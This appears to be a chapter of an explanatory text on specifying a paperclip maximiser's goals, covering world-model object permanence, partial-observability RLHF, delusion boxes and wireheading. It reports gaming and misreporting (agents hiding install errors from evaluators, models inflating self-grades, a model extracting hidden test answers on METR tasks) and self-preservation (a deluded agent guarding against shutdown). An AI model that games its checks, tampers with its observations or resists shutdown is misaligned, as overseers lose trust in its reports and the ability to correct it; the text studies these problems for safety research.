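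The information was still available to the predictor. When a box closed over a ball, a simple classifier could nearly always identify what was in the box from the encoder's output, for all three and a half seconds measured. The same classifier found the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes after half a second, and in none after that. So a history can contain everything needed to count a hidden object while the model that processes it still leaves the object out. In the damp room, such a model would give a count of zero as soon as the agent left, which would bring back the staring problem.

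These results apply to drawn scenes and to the predictor from V-JEPA 2's original training, not to the later version that controlled the arm. They also depend on how much of the scene the model is given. When the researchers hid 90% of the remaining picture, as in the model's training, one size of the model tracked the moving ball for 1.1 seconds.

#### Events that stop

Video models can also remember an object but fail to update it while it is out of view. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) tested whether processes such as pouring water and melting ice continue in a generated video while the camera turns away or something blocks the view, and found that current models have trouble with this. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) reports the same pattern in 9,600 videos from 23 models, which tended to resume an event from the point where the camera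 had left it. When one model family grew from 1.3 billion to 14 billion parameters, its score for the state of things that came back into view fell from 0.66 to 0.62.

A model that freezes whatever is out of view would overcount the paperclips in the damp room, the opposite error to treating them as gone. After 69 steps, it would still count 100 clips when only about 50 were left. It would also predict no further losses, so the agent would have no reason to dry the room.

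*LiveWorld* (2026) addresses the problem by giving the model one component that moves the unseen world forward in time and another that draws what the camera sees. Lin (2026), in *Persistent Computational State*, disagrees about the cause. The software that runs these models usually discards their internal state between requests, on the assumption that it can be recalculated. Lin argues that some of it cannot be, so for an important class of models, a fault in how people run the model shows up in the benchmarks as a fault in the model itself. If Lin is right, some of the frozen events are fairly easy to fix. But this would not explain the ball in the box, because there the model had access to the whole clip at once.

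#### Objects that move in unexpected ways

A model can also keep an object in memory and update its position, but do so incorrectly. *Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, 2026) used a simulated room where six blocks slide across the floor and bounce off the walls. The model receives camera images for 70 steps, then must predict each block's position for another 70 steps, given only the agent's own movements. The paper compared FloWM, a learnt model that stores the room as a grid seen from above, with a simple tracker that stores each block's position and speed as numbers. The tracker had a large advantage because the simulator gave it almost exact positions whenever a block was visible, while FloWM had to work from pixels.

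For blocks out of view, the tracker gave the exact square 91% of the time. FloWM's score depended on the network trained to read block positions from its grid. A large network found 89% of the blocks, and a much simpler one found 66%. If a utility function has to read a count out of a learnt model, the count may depend on both the model's memory and the method used to read it.

Both methods also relied on assumptions about how blocks move. FloWM's grid allowed for blocks that stand still or move one square parallel to a wall. When blocks moved diagonally, it found only 4% of them, and 11% after further training on diagonal movement. The tracker handled diagonal movement but allowed speeds of only zero or one square per step in each direction, and it found 5% of the faster blocks. Once the researchers allowed a speed of two, it found 94%.

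Counting paperclips is easier than this test in one respect, because a clip counts the same wherever it is. But its location matters if clips are more likely to be destroyed in some places than in others. An agent that believes its clips are on a shelf will overcount them if they have slid into a furnace and melted.

#### Training a model to remember

Researchers can train some of these abilities directly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, built 150 programs that generate animated scenes. In one scene, two marked boxes close over different objects, swap places and open again. They trained a video model on 1.5 million such clips. In blind comparisons by 20 people, it ranked first among the four models that continue a given video, and third among all 14 models tested. The ranking reflects which videos people preferred and doesn't measure how often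 the right object was in the right box.

Xie and Alanwar also trained V-JEPA 2's predictor, for just 3,000 steps, on scenes of balls in boxes. Before the training, its output put the ball in the closed box in at most 17% of scenes. Afterwards it did so in every scene, for as long as they kept the box closed, and almost never put a ball in a box that had been empty. But the training also made it hard for evidence to change the output. In another test, a ball was hidden without a box, and the last frames showed that it had gone. For more than a second of the gap before those frames, the output still favoured the ball being there in most scenes. The expected-count formula needs a model that keeps counting clips when they are out of view, but lowers its estimate when observations show that the bin is empty.

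### When the human evaluator sees only part of what happens

People who judge an agent's work also have to estimate what they cannot see. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object came from an early experiment in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits the reward function to people's comparisons. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out in general what happens when evaluators see only part of the behaviour they judge.

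In their model, *s* is everything that happened, *o* is what the person saw of it, and *G*(*s*) is how good it really was. The person gives each possible *s* a probability *B*(*s* | *o*) and judges the behaviour by

Σₛ B(s | o) × G(s)

This has the same form as the expected paperclip count. The person sensibly allows for what is out of view. But the standard training method assumes people see everything, so it treats their judgement of how good the behaviour looks as a measure of how good it is. With enough comparisons, it produces an agent that maximises how good its behaviour looks.

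Let *J* be the true average value of a way of behaving and *J*ₒ its average value in the evaluator's eyes. Let *E*⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates it and *E*⁻ the average amount by which the evaluator underestimates it. Then

Jₒ = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained agent with the best possible one. In *deceptive inflation*, the trained agent looks better and the evaluator overestimates it more. In *overjustification*, the trained agent is worse, but the evaluator underestimates it less because the agent has spent effort showing its work. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, and the agent that looks best is not actually the best, then that agent must show at least one of these failures.

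The proof starts from the fact that the agent that looks best has a higher *J*ₒ and a lower *J* than the agent that is best. Its *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must therefore be higher, which requires a higher *E*⁺, a lower *E*⁻, or both. A higher *E*⁺ together with the higher *J*ₒ is deceptive inflation, and a lower *E*⁻ together with the lower *J* is overjustification.

In one of their examples, an agent has to install a piece of software while a person reads the log. It can skip the installation, try it openly, or try it with a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the software, the person cannot tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. Suppose, for illustration, that the installation works half the time, and that success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and skipping 0. If the log doesn't mention the software, the person thinks there is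 a 10% chance of a hidden failure, so they value that outcome at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

| What the agent does | True average value | Value in the person's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 |
| Installs openly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 |

Training on this person's judgements favours hiding errors. With these numbers, a more suspicious person would prefer the agent to install openly, but only if they thought a hidden failure was more than about 83% likely. Suspicion can also lead to unwanted behaviour. In another of the paper's examples, the evaluator doubts that a silent log means success, so the agent learns to print a long report that the evaluator would rather not read.

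Hiding clips does not raise the expected paperclip count in this way, because the agent's history includes its own actions. An agent that has swept broken clips behind the machine can use its record of doing so when it estimates the state, whereas the person has only the log. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between *J*ₒ and *J* would disappear if the person knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about the environment. The person's average estimate would then be right for the same reason that opening the box of 200 clips or none does not change its expected count.

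A better training method could take the person's limited view into account. Lang and colleagues show that this helps, but that it may not be enough even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the person's beliefs. Suppose two outcomes look identical and the person thinks them equally likely. If the first were worth 10 more and the second 10 less, the average would be the same and the person would make all the same choices. In general, feedback cannot distinguish the true values *G* from *G* + *G*′ + *c*, where *c* is a constant and *G*′ is any difference for which

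Σₛ B(s | o) × G′(s) = 0 for every observation o

as long as some reward function could produce *G*′. The constant makes no difference to what the agent should do, but *G*′ can. In the installation example, a success looks the same whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. The feedback therefore fixes only the average value of the two kinds of success, and it is compatible with values that make hiding errors the best choice.

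The researchers tested both methods on four versions of their examples, using a simulated evaluator. The standard method never found the best behaviour. The method that allowed for the evaluator's limited view found it in three versions, but the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck, because the feedback in that version was not enough to determine the best behaviour.

This method requires somebody to know what the evaluator believes about everything that might have happened, which is unrealistic for a complicated environment. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes describing a person's belief about an agent's behaviour more simply, as a list of how strongly the person thinks certain features are present. For the robot hand, one feature would be whether it had really grasped the ball. For a paperclip factory, the list might include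 how many clips the evaluator thinks there are and how many of them would hold paper, without describing the rest of the building.

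## When the agent can change what it sees

So far, the agent has observed the workshop through the same camera, and the picture has depended only on what is in front of the camera. But the agent can replace, unplug or cover it. The agent may do this for a good reason, such as seeing better, or because changing its observations raises its score more than making paperclips does.

### Replacing the camera

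The simple function counts silver pixels and divides by 100. With 500 clips on the tray, each covering 100 pixels, it returns 500. The agent then replaces its 10-megapixel camera with a 40-megapixel one that has the same field of view. Each clip now covers 400 pixels, so the function returns 2,000 for the same tray. The camera swap is a *perceptual shift*, a change in the agent's sensors that alters the kind of observations it receives.

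Other changes also break the function. A thermal camera records temperature instead of colour, so its pictures contain no silver pixels and the score is zero. Scales under the tray would measure the clips better than any picture, but the function can't take a weight as input. If the camera is off for cleaning, there is no picture to score, so the programmer must have decided in advance whether the function should return zero, the previous score or an error.

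These mistakes affect what the agent does, because the planner applies the old function to the pictures it expects from the new sensor. Installing the 40-megapixel camera raises the predicted score by 1,500, as much as making 1,500 clips, so the agent may buy cameras instead of wire. If a missing picture scores zero, the agent may also avoid maintenance. Suppose the function scores one picture an hour, dust hides 25 of the 500 clips, and cleaning the lens takes two hours. Cleaning loses 2 × 475 = 950 points and then gains 25 points an hour, so it takes 38 hours of clean pictures to make up the loss. An agent due to stop before then would leave the lens dirty, even though cleaning it doesn't change the number of clips on the tray.

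A designer can deal with planned changes by writing an adapter, such as a short program that shrinks the new camera's pictures to the old size before the function scores them. But a paperclip maximiser that spread through space would eventually design sensors its makers had never thought of. It would have to write the adapters itself, and would judge them by the scores they produced. An adapter that shrinks the picture faithfully gives a score of 500, while one that replaces it with a solid silver rectangle gives the maximum of 100,000, whatever is on the tray.

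### The delusion box

The dishonest adapter is a *delusion box*, any device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. Ring and Orseau introduced the idea in their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* to study agents modelled on AIXI. They divided the environment into an ordinary inner world and a box between that world and the agent. When the world sends an observation *o*, the agent receives *d*(*o*), where *d* is a program the agent has chosen. At first, *d* leaves observations unchanged. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action in the world. The agent doesn't know this at the start, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to suspect the box exists.

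In a real workshop, the box could be a photograph taped in front of the lens or a program that edits the image file. Researchers call it *wireheading* when an agent tampers with the signal that measures its success. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) traces the word to experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food.

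Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe a chess agent that receives a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent agent tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one could alter its sensors so that they always report the maximum reward. Everitt and Hutter distinguish the reward a judge issues, which depends on the board, from the reward the agent receives, which also depends on what the agent has done to its sensors. An agent that maximises the reward it receives has a reason to tamper with its sensors, whereas one that scores its own estimate of the board does not.

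### When the box is worth using

Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ only in what they score and how they weight the future.

The first is a reinforcement-learning agent. Its observation includes a reward between 0 and 1, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let *r* be the average reward per step it would earn without using the box, if the box exists.

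If the agent tries to use the box, it receives 1 per step if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't. The attempt is therefore worth at least

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

If it works honestly, it receives *r* if the box exists and at best 1 if it doesn't. Honest work is therefore worth at most

p × r + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p(1 − r)

The agent will certainly use the box once *p* is greater than 1 − *p*(1 − *r*). Adding *p*(1 − *r*) to both sides gives *p*(2 − *r*) > 1, so the condition is

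p > 1/(2 − r)

The threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, for an agent that earns 0.5 by honest work, and 1/1.1, or about 0.91, for one that earns 0.9. The workshop agent has 500 clips on its tray and the best possible picture scores 100,000, so its honest score is 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. It therefore uses the box once it thinks the box is slightly more likely than not to exist.

The real threshold may be much lower, because this calculation compares the worst result of trying the box with the best result of honest work. If honest work earns *r* whether or not the box exists, and a failed attempt earns nothing, the agent uses the box once *p* is greater than *r*. For the workshop agent, that threshold is 0.5%. If the agent can try the box and return to work without losing any reward when nothing happens, it will try the box at any probability above zero.

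The second agent seeks a goal stated in terms of its observations. It receives a utility of 1 once, when the observations meet the goal, and each step of delay halves the value of that success. Suppose the goal is to see three pictures of a full tray in a row, and reaching it honestly takes ten steps. Honest work is then worth 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024. With the box, the agent needs only three fake pictures, which are worth *p* × 2⁻³, or *p*/8. It uses the box once

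p/8 > 1/1,024, that is, p > 1/128 = 2⁻⁷

A probability of less than 1% is therefore enough. In general, if faking takes *f* observations and the real task takes *l* steps, the threshold is 2 to the power *f* − *l*. Every extra step of real work halves the threshold, so the agent abandons long projects most readily.

The threshold is so low because the agent is impatient. If each step of delay reduced the value by 1% instead of half, the threshold would be 0.99⁷, or about 93%. A patient agent would need to be fairly sure the box would work before giving up a ten-step task. If it were certain, it would still have a reason to use the box, because faking is quicker than doing the task.

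The third agent receives a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. The real world is complicated and causes prediction errors, so this agent programs the box to show a sequence the agent already knows. Ring and Orseau argue that it does so once it assigns more than half its probability to environments that contain a box.

The fourth agent seeks knowledge, choosing actions whose results will rule out as many possible environments as it can. It learns nothing about the inner world from observations it has written itself, so Ring and Orseau argue that the best version of this agent will not keep using the box. They conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. But it avoids the box because it values new information, so its design doesn't help someone who wants an agent to make paperclips.

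Ring and Orseau support these results with arguments, and give proofs only where possible. Like AIXI, the agents need not be computable. The exact thresholds are therefore a poor guide to when a real machine would tamper, but the incentive to tamper follows directly from what the first three agents score.

It doesn't extend to the expected paperclip count, which, unlike the second agent's goal, also depends on the agent's past actions. If the agent told the box to show a full tray and then saw one, that count would not rise, as long as the agent's world model included the box.

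### Why a deluded agent may protect itself

An agent that has given itself the maximum reward may not be harmless, even if it seems to have no further use for the world. Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a human drug user, except that the agent only has to replace the reward, so it can still receive other information from the world and reason about it.

This matters if something could stop the agent from running. Suppose it plans over 1,000 steps and the box gives it a reward of 1 at each step, but there is a 0.1% chance at each step that somebody will switch it off permanently. Its expected total is about 632, which would rise to about 952 if it could cut the chance to 0.01%. Paperclips add nothing to either total. The agent's reward per step is already at its maximum, so it can increase the total only by running for longer.

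Ring and Orseau make this precise with an agent whose program is stored in the inner world, where the environment can change it. They define a *survival agent* as one that receives a utility of 1 for as long as its original program remains unchanged, and 0 otherwise. They then show that the best reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box acts exactly like the best survival agent under the following conditions:

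- The environment can leave the original program in place or replace it with a "simpleton" program, which always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0.
- Information about the real world, including the real reward, still reaches the agent alongside the fake reward.
- The agent already knows exactly how its environment works.

While the original program runs, it can always set the reward to 1, so the best agent always receives 1. If the simpleton replaces it, the reward is 0. So the reward is 1 exactly when the original program has survived, which is the survival agent's utility function.

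These conditions are restrictive. Ring and Orseau expect an agent that has to learn about its environment to behave similarly, but they do not prove this. The agent must also care about the future. One that valued only its next reward would have little reason to guard against being switched off next week.

The goal-seeking agent's behaviour is less clear, because its fake observations replace the real ones and so it cannot see threats. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first look for a safe state in which to use the box, for example by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. An agent that has lost interest in paperclips could then be as dangerous to the people who run the workshop as one that still wants to make them.

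### Experiments with tampering

#### Tomatoes and buckets

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents a set of small simulated worlds for testing agents for problems of this kind. In one, an agent walks around a grid and waters tomato plants by stepping on them. At each step, every watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out. The agent's reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered, while a second score, hidden from the agent, counts those that really are. If the agent enters the cell that contains a bucket, the bucket goes over its head and every tomato looks watered.

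If the agent stays under the bucket for a whole 100-step episode, it gets the maximum reward at every step. A tomato watered at the start has only a 0.97¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 5%, of still being watered at the end.

Leike and colleagues trained two learning programs that were standard at the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learnt to earn a high reward by changing their observations, and both did badly on the hidden score. The researchers acknowledged that the test may seem unfair, since the agent has no way to tell that the bucket is bad. The bucket might have been a clever solution, such as a switch for a sprinkler that waters everything at once. The two would look the same to the agent, so a reward based only on how the tomatoes look cannot favour the sprinkler over the bucket.

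In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models a text version of the same world, without training them on it. They ran each model for 100 episodes of up to 50 steps and recorded both scores.

| Model | Score for tomatoes that looked watered | Score for tomatoes that were watered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
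| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Estimated maximum | about 55 | about 15 |

Çağatan and Zhao consider the two GPT models' large gaps consistent with exploiting the observations. But the prompts described only the grid, the agent and the available actions, not the goal or the reward, and a model that entered the bucket cell by accident would also show a gap. The maxima are estimates based on the 2017 experiment, whose episodes could be twice as long. Even half of 55 is about twice what GPT-5-mini scored, so it evidently didn't spend whole episodes under the bucket. The researchers later trained smaller models on four of the worlds, but not the one with the tomatoes. Rewards widened the gap between the visible and hidden scores in some cases.

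#### A button that resets the reward

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested tampering more directly. The agents had to find a key and open a door in a small grid. Besides a reward for finishing, they received smaller rewards for satisfying artificial needs, such as seeing a new view or picking something up. Each need has a level *h* and a weight *w*. The total drive is

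V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

and the extra reward at each step is the amount by which *V* falls. Metoyer chose the weights by a computer search through possible rewards, looking for those that helped agents learn their tasks. The winning reward worked well. Averaged over the whole of training, agents completed the task in about 83% of episodes.

Metoyer then trained new agents with the same reward and an extra action, a button that set all four needs to zero. Pressing it at the start of an episode immediately gave a reward of about 0.64. The average success rate fell to about 14%, below that of agents trained with no extra reward. Metoyer had publicly registered his prediction of this collapse before running the test, which used 20 training runs with the button and 20 without. The reward had done well in the search partly because the agents there had no such button.

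The agents pressed the button without having calculated that it was the best plan. In an earlier study by Metoyer, agents with a similar button stopped solving their task even though solving it would have earned them more. In the newer test, pressing the button could add at most 0.64 to the reward per episode. Ring and Orseau's agents use the box because it maximises their score, whereas Metoyer's learnt an easily found shortcut and then failed to find something better. Agents can therefore tamper even when a perfect planner with the same reward would finish the task.

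#### Models that mark their own work

Africa and Ting studied language models that grade their own answers. Their theory uses a version of the delusion box in which the agent knows the box exists and can always use it. Suppose tampering earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step, honest work earns at most *r*, which is below 1, and the discount factor is *γ*. Tampering forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, while working for one step and then tampering is worth at most r + γ + γ² + …. The difference is at least 1 − *r* for every *γ*, so even a very patient agent has no reason to work honestly first.

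Researchers trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. In one group, the reward depended on the real quality of the answer. In a second, the model also graded itself, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In a third, the model's own grade was the reward. When Llama summarised news articles in the third group, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the first group.

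Part of this result follows from the experiment's design. In the third group, the quality of the answer had no effect on the reward, so training gave the models no reason to improve it. The models were also overconfident without any incentive. Their grades for their own summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when the grades determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not, so more than half of the inflation may have been unrelated to reward. Mistral still reached an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Separating the grade from the reward helped, but Africa and Ting caution that more capable models could inflate their grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether people deploy them.

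### What cheating on a test does and doesn't show

Cheating can also greatly change the measured ability of a much more capable model. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June. METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and reports a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It counted the model as cheating when it exploited a bug in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

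The time horizon is about 11.3 hours if METR counts these attempts as failures, as it usually does, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement, and notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

The results show a wide gap between scoring well on the tests and doing the tasks as intended, but they do not show that GPT-5.6 Sol has a utility function over its observations. No programmer wrote one into it, and the behaviour has several other possible explanations. For example, training may have rewarded passing tests by any method, or the model may have misjudged which methods were allowed. An agent that valued only its observations would be just as satisfied with a false message on its screen saying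 it had passed. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for ways to pass METR's actual tests, which an agent could do without valuing what appears on its screen.

### Whether trained agents value reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that reinforcement learning need not produce agents that care about reward. In the methods he had in mind, when an action leads to reward, the training algorithm adjusts the network to strengthen the computations behind that action. This may leave the agent with habits or goals that led to reward during training, without any goal that refers to reward.

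He calls an agent rewarded for eating pizza a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting the reward without eating the pizza to eating the pizza without getting the reward. High reward during training doesn't show whether an agent values the reward or the pizza, because the two always came together. A delusion box would provide the reward without the pizza, so an agent that had come to value pizza would have a reason to avoid it.

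Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly without planning through a model of the world. Both recent tampering experiments used such methods, but they don't refute him. Metoyer's agents tried the button during training and were rewarded for pressing it, so training strengthened the habit. To find out whether they valued the reward, somebody would have to disconnect the button and see whether they looked for another way to get reward or just kept pressing.

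The forum discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern, who disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Planning agents are the clearest case. An agent that predicts the reward from each plan and picks the plan with the highest total is literally searching for reward, however it got its predictions.

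Language models raise a different difficulty because they have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. Unlike an agent that starts without the concept, they can aim at reward early in training, and training could then strengthen that aim. Turner has accepted this point and now thinks direct reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, but he still expects that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually trained a model towards more serious kinds of gaming and gave it the chance to rewrite its own reward function, which it almost never did.

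His argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that today's trained systems would enter a delusion box whenever they found one. It doesn't help a designer who writes a utility function over observations and gives it to a planner. The planner has no habits from training to keep it at the wire-bending machine. It compares the pictures it expects to see after a day's work and inside the box, and chooses the box because that picture scores higher.

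## Scoring the agent's model of the world instead

An agent whose utility function scores pictures has a reason to enter the delusion box. The function could instead score the agent's estimate of the world's state. Suppose a storeroom holds either 1,000 paperclips or none, and the agent considers the two equally likely. It can install an accurate camera there or send itself a fake feed that always shows 1,000 paperclips.

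A function that counts the clips in the picture returns 1,000 for the fake feed. For the honest camera, it returns 1,000 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 500, so the agent prefers the fake feed. A function that uses the state estimate also gives the honest camera an average of 500, because the agent will find out whether the room is full or empty. The fake feed shows the same picture in both cases, so the agent learns nothing from it and the expected count stays at 500.

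| What the function reads | Average score with the honest camera | Score with the fake feed |
|---|---|---|
| The picture | 500 | 1,000 |
| The state estimate | 500 | 500 |

The agent no longer gains anything by deceiving itself, but it doesn't lose anything either, because nothing it could learn in this example would change what it does. That changes if rain is about to ruin 600 loose clips and the agent has time for one trip to save them. The storeroom has space for all 600 if it is empty and for none if it is full, while a shed has space for 400. An agent that watches the fake feed takes 400 clips to the shed and expects 900 in total. An agent with the honest camera saves 600 if the storeroom is empty and 400 if it is full. Before it looks, it expects 1,000 in total, so the honest camera is worth 100 clips more than the fake feed.

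### Hibbard's two steps

Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, developed this idea in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) in response to Dewey and to Ring and Orseau. His agent infers a model of the environment from its history, then computes utility from the model's internal states.

The candidate models are programs that can include random events. The agent chooses the program *q* with the largest value of

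P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|)

Here *P*(*h* | *q*) is the probability that the program would produce the observations in the history *h*, given the agent's actions, and |*q*| is the program's length in bits. A program that is ten bits longer than its rival must therefore make the history more than 1,024 times as probable to win. The utility of the history is then

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

where *z* is a possible record of the model's internal states and *u_q*(*h*, *z*) is the utility of that record together with the history. This is the same kind of weighted average as the expected paperclip count, but now the agent has to learn the model that supplies the states.

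The designer must therefore write the utility function before the model exists. Hibbard distinguishes three cases:

- The designer knows the environment completely, as in chess. The model can be part of the agent from the start, and the utility function can refer to it directly.
- The designer knows something about the environment, but it is too complex to program in advance. The physical world belongs here. The designer writes a specification, and the agent looks for a structure in its learnt model that matches it.
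- The designer knows nothing about the environment. A model-based utility function is then impossible.

He argues that in the third case a goal defined over observations would be no easier to write, because a designer who knew nothing about the environment could not say which observations were good. A reward signal would solve this only because its sender already knew what the agent should be doing.

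A specification could contain text, pictures, tables of numbers or almost anything else. For paperclips, it might include photographs, a drawing of the bent wire and a range of weights. Hibbard assumes that some algorithm can match these to the learnt model, but doesn't describe one. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps exploring. To build the model, the agent starts with a temporary utility function that rewards learning, and later switches to its permanent one.

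### Two small worlds with a delusion box

Hibbard's first example is a world with three variables, *s*, *r* and *v*, each true or false. At each step, *r* takes the previous value of *s*, and *v* takes the previous value of *r*. The new *s* is true if exactly one of the old *r* and *v* was true, with a 1% chance of the opposite. The agent sees *s* and *v* but never *r*. It can also switch on a delusion box that replaces both observations with values it chooses. Its utility is 1 when one of its other actions matches "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise.

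Hibbard argues that with enough training the agent will very probably learn the true rules. Apart from the occasional 1% events, the observations repeat a sequence of seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to track seven steps, so the simplest explanation includes a third variable, which matches the specification.

An agent that leaves the box off always knows *r*, because *r* is the value of *s* from the step before. If it switches the box on, it has to work out *r* from old observations, and the 1% errors accumulate. After a hundred steps, it would match *r* only about 66% of the time. Fake observations can't make up for this because the utility depends on *r*, so the agent leaves the box off.

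In the second example, the goal refers to a variable the agent can see. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value, and the agent scores 1 whenever it predicts the next value correctly. With the box off, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, which gives

3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.875

If the box is always on, the agent can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5. The box changes the observation but not the variable. The agent can learn the difference by using the box briefly and then switching it off, because the observation returns to its earlier value.

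Hibbard acknowledges that he argues by example and doesn't prove that any broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion. In both of his worlds, the agent's actions don't affect the variables it is trying to match, so the examples don't cover an agent that changes the world it is measuring. The examples also depend on chance events. Without them, an agent that had learnt the exact rules could predict everything and would have no further use for accurate observations, so it would be indifferent to the box, like the agent with the storeroom and no loose clips.

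### Taking its own tampering into account

The agent's estimate stays at 500 only if the agent allows for having faked the feed. It sees a picture of 1,000 clips with probability 1 whether the room is full or empty, so the probability that the room is full is

(0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

If the agent updated as though the camera were accurate, it would assign a probability of 0 to seeing the picture when the room is empty. Its probability that the room holds 1,000 paperclips would then be 1, and the expected count would jump to 1,000. An agent that foresaw this jump would choose the fake feed, just as it did when the utility function scored the picture. This is why Hibbard's utility function depends on actions as well as observations.

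An agent that can alter its own memory might plan to start the fake feed tonight and erase every record of having done so, so that tomorrow it would sincerely believe the room was full. This plan gets a score of 1,000 if the planner scores the estimate the agent will hold tomorrow, but 500 if it uses today's knowledge to predict the actual state of the room. Hibbard's formula avoids this problem because it scores the complete history, which his agent cannot edit. But his framework leaves out the agent's physical implementation, and a real agent stores its history in a device whose contents it could alter.

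Later work has widened the theory without removing this gap. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function on histories and prove that a best way of acting exists. This raises the question of how to score a history that stops, because some of the environments AIXI considers make predictions only up to a point. Earlier researchers interpreted this as a chance that the agent dies.

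In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent can earn 1 per step safely, or 2 per step with a 50% chance of ending the interaction each time. If the first reward counts half and each later one counts half as much as the one before, the safe choice is worth 1 and the risky choice 2/3. An agent that adds up rewards gets nothing after the interaction ends. Paperclips in a warehouse would outlast the agent, so a paperclip function has to give some credit for them even when the history stops. Wyeth and Hutter also consider treating the missing predictions as ignorance about what comes next, and they know of no strong argument that missing predictions usually correspond to death. Under either interpretation, the function takes a history as input, and somebody has to specify how to infer the paperclips from it.

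### When the agent's concepts change

The exercise of writing a paperclip maximiser's utility function comes from *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022), by the researcher Beren Millidge. He agrees that applying the utility function to the agent's state estimate solves some problems. The agent can count clips it isn't looking at, and a better camera doesn't change the count as long as the agent learns how the new pictures relate to the world, but he has two objections to the approach.

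The first concerns an *ontology shift*, a change in the basic concepts of the agent's world model. Suppose the workshop agent's first model is a list of objects, each with a code for its type, and paperclips have code 17. The utility function counts the entries with that code. The agent then discovers that it predicts better with a model that divides the room into tiny cubes and records how much steel each one contains. This model has no list of objects, so the function has nothing to count. Another model might keep the list but use code 17 for screws. The function would still return a number, and the planner would start to maximise screws. In both cases, the agent's model of the world has improved, but its utility function no longer counts paperclips.

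Millidge considers the second objection much more serious. Even if the agent eventually settles on one set of concepts, a designer who wants to write the function in advance has to know how a future superintelligence will represent paperclips. He thinks nobody could get all the details right, though he admits he cannot prove it. He also warns that an agent with a mangled utility function might still be dangerous, depending on how much the damage reduced its ability to gain power.

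A utility function over observations still applies when the agent changes its model of the world, because a camera's pictures keep the same format whatever theory the agent uses to explain them. A utility function over the agent's state estimate can be about paperclips themselves, but it is defined in terms of a particular model and may not apply to the next one. The agent would need a way to carry its goal from one model to the next.

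### De Blanc's method for translating a goal

De Blanc (2011) proposes one such method in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He describes an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces this model with a quantum one in which atoms are not basic objects, it can no longer look up the temperature and has to work out what its goal now means.

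His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. An action moves the model from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state produces observations with certain probabilities. The utility function *U*₀ gives a number to every state of the old model. The method constructs a map φ that gives, for each state *j* of the new model, the probability φ(*i* | *j*) that it corresponds to each old state *i*. The new utility is then the average

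U₁(j) = Σᵢ φ(i | j) × U₀(i)

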